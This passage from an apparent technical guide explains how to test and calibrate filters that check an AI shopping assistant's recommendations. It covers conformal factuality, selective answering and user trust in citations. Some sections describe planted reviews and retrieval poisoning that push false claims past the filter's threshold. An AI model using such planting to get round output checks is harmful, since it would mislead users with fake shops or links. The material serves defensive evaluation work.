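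A random sample will contain few fake shops, so the test also needs deliberately bad cases. The tester can change 1.4 kg to 1.9 kg in a correct draft, attach the Tarn 3's review to the Tarn 2, add an unregistered package name, or put a planted review among the saved search results. The test should also include difficult good cases, such as a new workshop's tent or a weight given in pounds, to show where the filter rejects too much.

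Made-up errors are often too easy to catch. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, had a model turn true claims into errors it might plausibly make. They then asked the model whether it could have written each altered claim, and replaced those for which it answered no. Even good made-up errors show only how the filter handles errors of that kind, so results on them shouldn't be averaged with results on real drafts.

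### What no errors in 300 trials shows

Suppose an operator tests the filter on 300 bad items and it stops every one. The true false acceptance rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 trials, this gives 0.99%. For 20 fake shops, it gives 14%, so a perfect score on 20 shops is weak evidence.

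All 300 items have to be bad, because a good item can't reveal a false acceptance. If 5% of the assistant's recommendations are bad, a random sample would need about 6,000 recommendations to include 300 bad ones. The items should also come from different answers, because errors tend to cluster within an answer, so 300 items from 60 answers provide less information than 300 from separate answers.

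### How many good items the filter withholds

The effect on users also depends on how many bad items the assistant produces. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are fake (an assumed rate, not a measured one), and that the filter catches 90% of fakes and rejects 63% of good items, as the rule requiring four supporting pages did in FORGE.

The filter stops 45 fakes and passes 5. It passes about 352 of the 950 good items and withholds the other 598, so about 93% of what it withholds is good. The share of fakes among the recommendations users see falls from 5% to 1.4%, but users lose almost two-thirds of the good ones.

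The same filter gives very different results if the assumption changes.

| Fakes among 1,000 recommendations | Fakes released | Good items withheld | Withheld items that were good (%) | Released items that are fake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 624 | 98.6 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 5 | 598 | 93.0 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 30 | 441 | 62.0 | 10.4 |

Reducing false rejections helps much more here than catching the last few fakes. A filter that also caught 90% of the 50 fakes but rejected only 2% of good items would withhold 64 items, 19 of them good.

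### When to release an item

Whether to accept such losses depends on what a mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is good, $B$ the benefit to the user of seeing a good item, and $L$ the loss from a bad one. Showing the item is worth $pB - (1-p)L$ on average, and withholding it is worth nothing. The filter should therefore show the item if $pB > (1-p)L$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

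Suppose a good meal from a restaurant tip is worth $10 to the user and a bad one costs $20. The filter should show the tip if it is more than 67% likely to be good. Now suppose a correct link to a bank's login page saves the user $1 worth of effort and a fake one costs $5,000. The threshold is 99.98%, or at most one bad link in about 5,000. These amounts are invented, but any reasonable ones would put the two thresholds far apart.

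Showing that a filter meets the bank's threshold would take about 15,000 released links with no bad ones. That is a good reason to use the exact-match rule for banks instead of a model's score.

Withholding an item may be worth something other than zero, because the user will do something else instead. If that alternative is worth $V$, the threshold becomes $(L+V)/(L+B)$. A bank's customer can read the address on the back of a card, so $V$ is close to $B$ and the threshold rises toward 1. But if the user is likely to search the web and click on a scam advertisement, $V$ is negative and the threshold falls.

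### Turning a score into a probability

The release rule requires a probability, and a verifier's score can be used directly as one only if it is **calibrated**, meaning that 90% of items scoring 0.9 are good. To check this, the operator groups labeled items by score and counts the good ones. If 156 of the 200 items scoring around 0.9 are good, the filter should treat that score as a 78% probability, which is enough to release a restaurant tip. The operator should do this separately for each type of item, since 0.9 may mean something different for a weight than for a shop.

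Adding bad cases to the test set distorts these probabilities. Suppose half of the test items are bad, and 90% of the test items with a certain score are good, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 5% of real items are bad, the odds that an item is good before it is scored are 19 to 1, rather than 1 to 1 as in the test. The odds for that score are therefore 19 times higher, at 171 to 1, or a 99.4% probability. This correction assumes that real bad items score like the ones in the test.

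The scoring method also matters. Chen and colleagues found that scores on a numerical scale worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, and that averaging several replies helped. Asking the model to reason step by step or highlight the evidence did not reliably improve the scores. Larger models weren't reliably better scorers, and in one family they were worse.

### Selective answering

**Selective answering** means releasing only the answers that pass a confidence test. Its two main measures are coverage, the share of questions for which the system releases an answer, and precision, the share of released answers that are correct. The table shows Sedoc and colleagues' results when Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 graduate-level science questions.

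| Condition for release | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Withheld answers that were correct (%) | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet attacks and defends its answer in one reply | 63 | 83.9 | 70.3 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts the argument | 77 | 84.2 | 52.2 | About 3 |
| Haiku accepts after at least one challenge | 65 | 89.9 | 60.9 | About 6 |
| Eight separate samples all agree | 72 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 8 |

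Simple agreement had higher coverage and precision than the stricter cross-examination, using slightly more calls. But the samples agreed on a wrong answer to 12 questions, and Haiku rejected 8 of those answers. When both methods approved an answer, it was correct 96.3% of the time, with 54% coverage.

In every row, more than half of the withheld answers were correct. In an extreme case, where a small verifier, Flash-Lite, checked answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97.3% of the released answers were correct, but so were 90.7% of those withheld. High precision can mean only that the assistant was already accurate, so an operator should always compare the released answers with the withheld ones.

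Results can also reverse in one subject. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier was right on 59% of released answers and 31% of withheld ones. On the 25 engineering questions, it was right on 31% of released answers and 56% of withheld ones. With so few questions this may be chance, but a filter with that pattern would be worse than none, and the pattern would not be visible in the overall average.

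### Conformal factuality

Selective answering keeps or rejects a whole answer, while **conformal factuality**, Mohri and Hashimoto's method, removes individual claims and gives a mathematical guarantee about what remains. The operator chooses a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claims. "False" means that a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia, doesn't support the claim, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the reference.

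1. Split each answer into claims and score them. The best practical score in the original tests came from having the model write five more answers and counting how many of them supported the claim.
2. Collect $n$ answers in which people have labeled every claim. This is the calibration set. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim, $r_i$. A filter that keeps only claims scoring above $r_i$ removes every false claim from that answer.
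3. Sort these $n$ values and take the $k$th smallest as the threshold $q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above $q$, and merge them into readable text.

The proof is short. Suppose the calibration answers and the new one are **exchangeable**, meaning that they could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The new answer's own $r$ is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the sorted list. The chance that it is no higher than the $k$th smallest calibration value is

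$$\frac{k}{n+1} \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Whenever that happens, the threshold removes all of the new answer's false claims.

In a toy example, the highest-scoring false claims in each of nine calibration answers score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. For a target of 80%, $k$ is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest of these scores, 0.70. If the claim about the tent's weight scores 0.90, the one about the dry night 0.75 and the one about the price 0.60, the filter keeps the first two and removes the third, even if the price is correct.

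A target of 90% raises the threshold to 0.95, and the filter removes all three claims. Nine answers are too few for a 95% target, because $k$ would be 10. The method needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration answers, which is 19 for a 95% target and about 5,000 for the bank link.

#### What the guarantee costs

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 answers, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. Before filtering, only about 25% of the biographies GPT-4 wrote had no false claims. Raising that share to 80% required removing about half of the claims. For questions from Google searches, a gain of about 15 percentage points required removing a quarter of the claims, and for math problems a similar gain required removing about a tenth.

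The guarantee averages over questions, so a 90% target can hold overall while failing badly for one type of question. If 95% of 900 product descriptions are free of false claims but only 45% of 100 answers with shop links are, the overall rate is still 90%. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into halves, one to set the threshold and one to test it, the results had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. An operator who sets a threshold once from 25 answers could easily end up well below the target.

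#### Why attackers break it

Exchangeability fails when an attacker plants pages after the operator sets the threshold. The calibration set contains the assistant's ordinary mistakes, which tend to score low because they are guesses. A planted claim can appear on several retrieved pages and in every sample the model generates, so it may score 0.98 and pass a threshold of 0.70. A larger calibration set of ordinary mistakes wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

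Chen and colleagues tested the guarantee on biographies, math problems and search questions, with reference texts that contained the information needed to answer. They set the threshold using claims from GPT-4, then applied it to answers from other models. The share of answers without false claims often fell below the target, especially for high targets and math problems. Replacing the assistant with a new one could cause the same problem, so every upgrade requires a new calibration set.

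Replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones sharply reduced the share of fully correct answers. Setting a very high target recovered some of the loss but also removed most of the true claims.

Adding false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee if their share was at least as large as in the test answers. With 25% false claims in the test answers and only 10% in the calibration set, the results stayed far below the target. With 25% in both, the method met its target but returned many more empty answers. An operator can't know in advance what share an attacker will achieve.

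Empty answers count as correct under the guarantee, so a filter can meet any target by deleting every claim. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers have any claims left, and whether those claims are enough to answer the question. Any filter's test results should include both measures.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) also criticizes filtering for often leaving answers incomplete or unhelpful. Its method uses the calibration set to change how the model samples its answers instead of filtering them afterward. This might leave fewer gaps, but an attack that the calibration set doesn't represent would presumably defeat this method too.

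### What to do when a check fails

A filter can respond to a failed check in five ways.

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the part | The answer works without it | The remaining text changes meaning |
| Correct it | The evidence gives the right value | The correction undermines the recommendation |
| Search again | A page failed to load, or one fact is missing | Delay, and possibly more planted pages |
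| Label it as unverified | A mistake would be cheap, or the user can check easily | The user ignores the label |
| Decline to answer | The failed part was the point of the question | The user goes somewhere worse |

**Deleting** a failed claim is the simplest response, but the surrounding text then needs repair. If the filter removes "The Tarn 3 is the newer model" from a paragraph about two tents, an "it" in the next sentence may refer to the wrong tent. Mohri and Hashimoto have GPT-4 merge the remaining claims into new prose, and their guarantee assumes that this step neither adds nor drops a claim. A filter that rewrites text should run the checks again on the final version.

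Deletion can also remove the answer itself. In one of their math examples, GPT-4 got one of three terms wrong and so gave the wrong sum. The method removed both the bad step and the sum, which left a correct but unfinished solution. That may be useful to a student, but a shopper who asks for a tent's price and receives only its weight still doesn't have an answer.

Making a claim less specific is often better than deleting it. In Mohri and Hashimoto's example, Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, but the answer "Kentucky" is also correct and much easier to support. Likewise, if shops list slightly different prices, the filter could change "$289" to "about $300", provided the evidence supports the vaguer figure.

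A correction should copy its value from the evidence so that the model doesn't guess again. If a follow-up search is inconclusive, the filter has to use one of the other responses.

A filter that can't confirm part of an answer should mark that part and still show the rest. One user in a study of an AI writing assistant described its "not enough information" replies as "hard stops" and wanted partial answers instead. Sedoc and colleagues suggest sending rejected questions to a stronger model or a person, though they didn't test this. Since more than half of the rejected answers in their Claude tests were correct, the second check would often approve the original answer.

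### Time and computing cost

Few studies measure how long users wait. Sedoc and colleagues counted model calls instead, because waiting times depend on how busy the provider's servers are. A single round of cross-examination took about three to six calls per question. Allowing up to six attempts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro answering and GPT-5.5-pro checking, raised this to about 29. Coverage with this setup was 75%, compared with 57% for a single attempt with the weaker Flash-Lite, and precision was the same.

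The number of calls can be a misleading guide to delay, because some calls can run at the same time. Eight separate samples run in parallel take about as long as the slowest one. In a cross-examination, each question has to wait for the previous reply, so six calls in sequence may take longer than eight in parallel. Operators should measure the delay, including for the slowest answers.

Small dedicated verifiers save the most computation. Chen and colleagues report that an entailment model with 184 million parameters scored claims about as well as much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But their estimates for a single 2,000-token call imply that the 20-billion-parameter model they used needs only about 29 times as much computation as the small one. The hundredfold figure may include the repeated calls that some of their scoring methods average. Either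 way, a filter could check every claim with the small model and use the large one only for borderline scores.

### Whether people check citations

Users seldom open citations, so an operator shouldn't count on them to catch what the filter misses. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some groups got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random ones from other people's questions.

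Participants checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). This overstates how often they verified an answer, because "checking" meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, which can't show whether the page supports the answer. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one.

Citations made people trust the answers more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. When people looked at the random addresses, this increase disappeared. They rated those answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance.

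In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links raised trust by about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Ding and colleagues' participants did notice a difference, perhaps because the random links in that study often had nothing to do with the question.

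Both experiments asked people how much they trusted an answer, and neither involved spending money. Li and Aral warn that results for product searches may differ. Still, a filter that shows citations without checking them may make false answers more convincing.

Professional researchers check more, but not consistently. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics use AI tools for their own work. Several put off checking until they needed the information for a paper. Others skipped it when an answer matched what they already knew, and six noticed errors but let them pass. One participant found that a quotation was genuine and then accepted the next two without checking them.

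Some checks failed even when people made the effort. Searching a paper for the assistant's words found nothing if the assistant had paraphrased, and some papers with relevant-looking titles didn't support the claim. A filter can make checking easier by linking to the exact passage and quoting it word for word.

### Whether warnings help

Warnings can reduce trust in good and bad information alike. Li and Aral showed some participants answers with orange highlighting where the AI was less certain, and showed others answers that also had green highlighting where it was highly certain. Both versions lowered trust. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the answer, so the warnings didn't prompt them to investigate.

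In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had more encouraging results with a different kind of label. They tested a writing assistant on 26 creative professionals. One version underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red according to how well it matched its source, and a click opened the source at that passage. Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, and people hovered over citations an average of 21.4 times, up from 3.5.

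The sixfold increase is less impressive than it looks because about 95% of those mouse movements were over the colored underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Use of the ordinary citation numbers, which both versions had, fell from about 3.5 to 1.2 per person. People opened slightly more sources with the colored version (2.6 compared with 1.8), but the difference could be due to chance.

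The colors directed attention to the right places. People looked at each low-confidence quotation almost four times as often as at each high-confidence one. Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found 79 wrong. They didn't check the other 1,256, so the study shows that the warnings were accurate but not how many wrong quotations got a green line. To estimate how many errors a filter misses, a test also has to sample the items it releases.

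An answer's wording may also prompt people to check its source. In Sohn, Hong and Park's pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, people opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. But the study had only six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that when people didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an irrelevant citation but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, although they had no way to tell the two apart.

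Given this evidence, a label is a reasonable response when the filter can't confirm a tent's weight, because a mistake would do little harm. Replacing the link is safer for a shop that the filter can't confirm, because the user can ignore a label and click.
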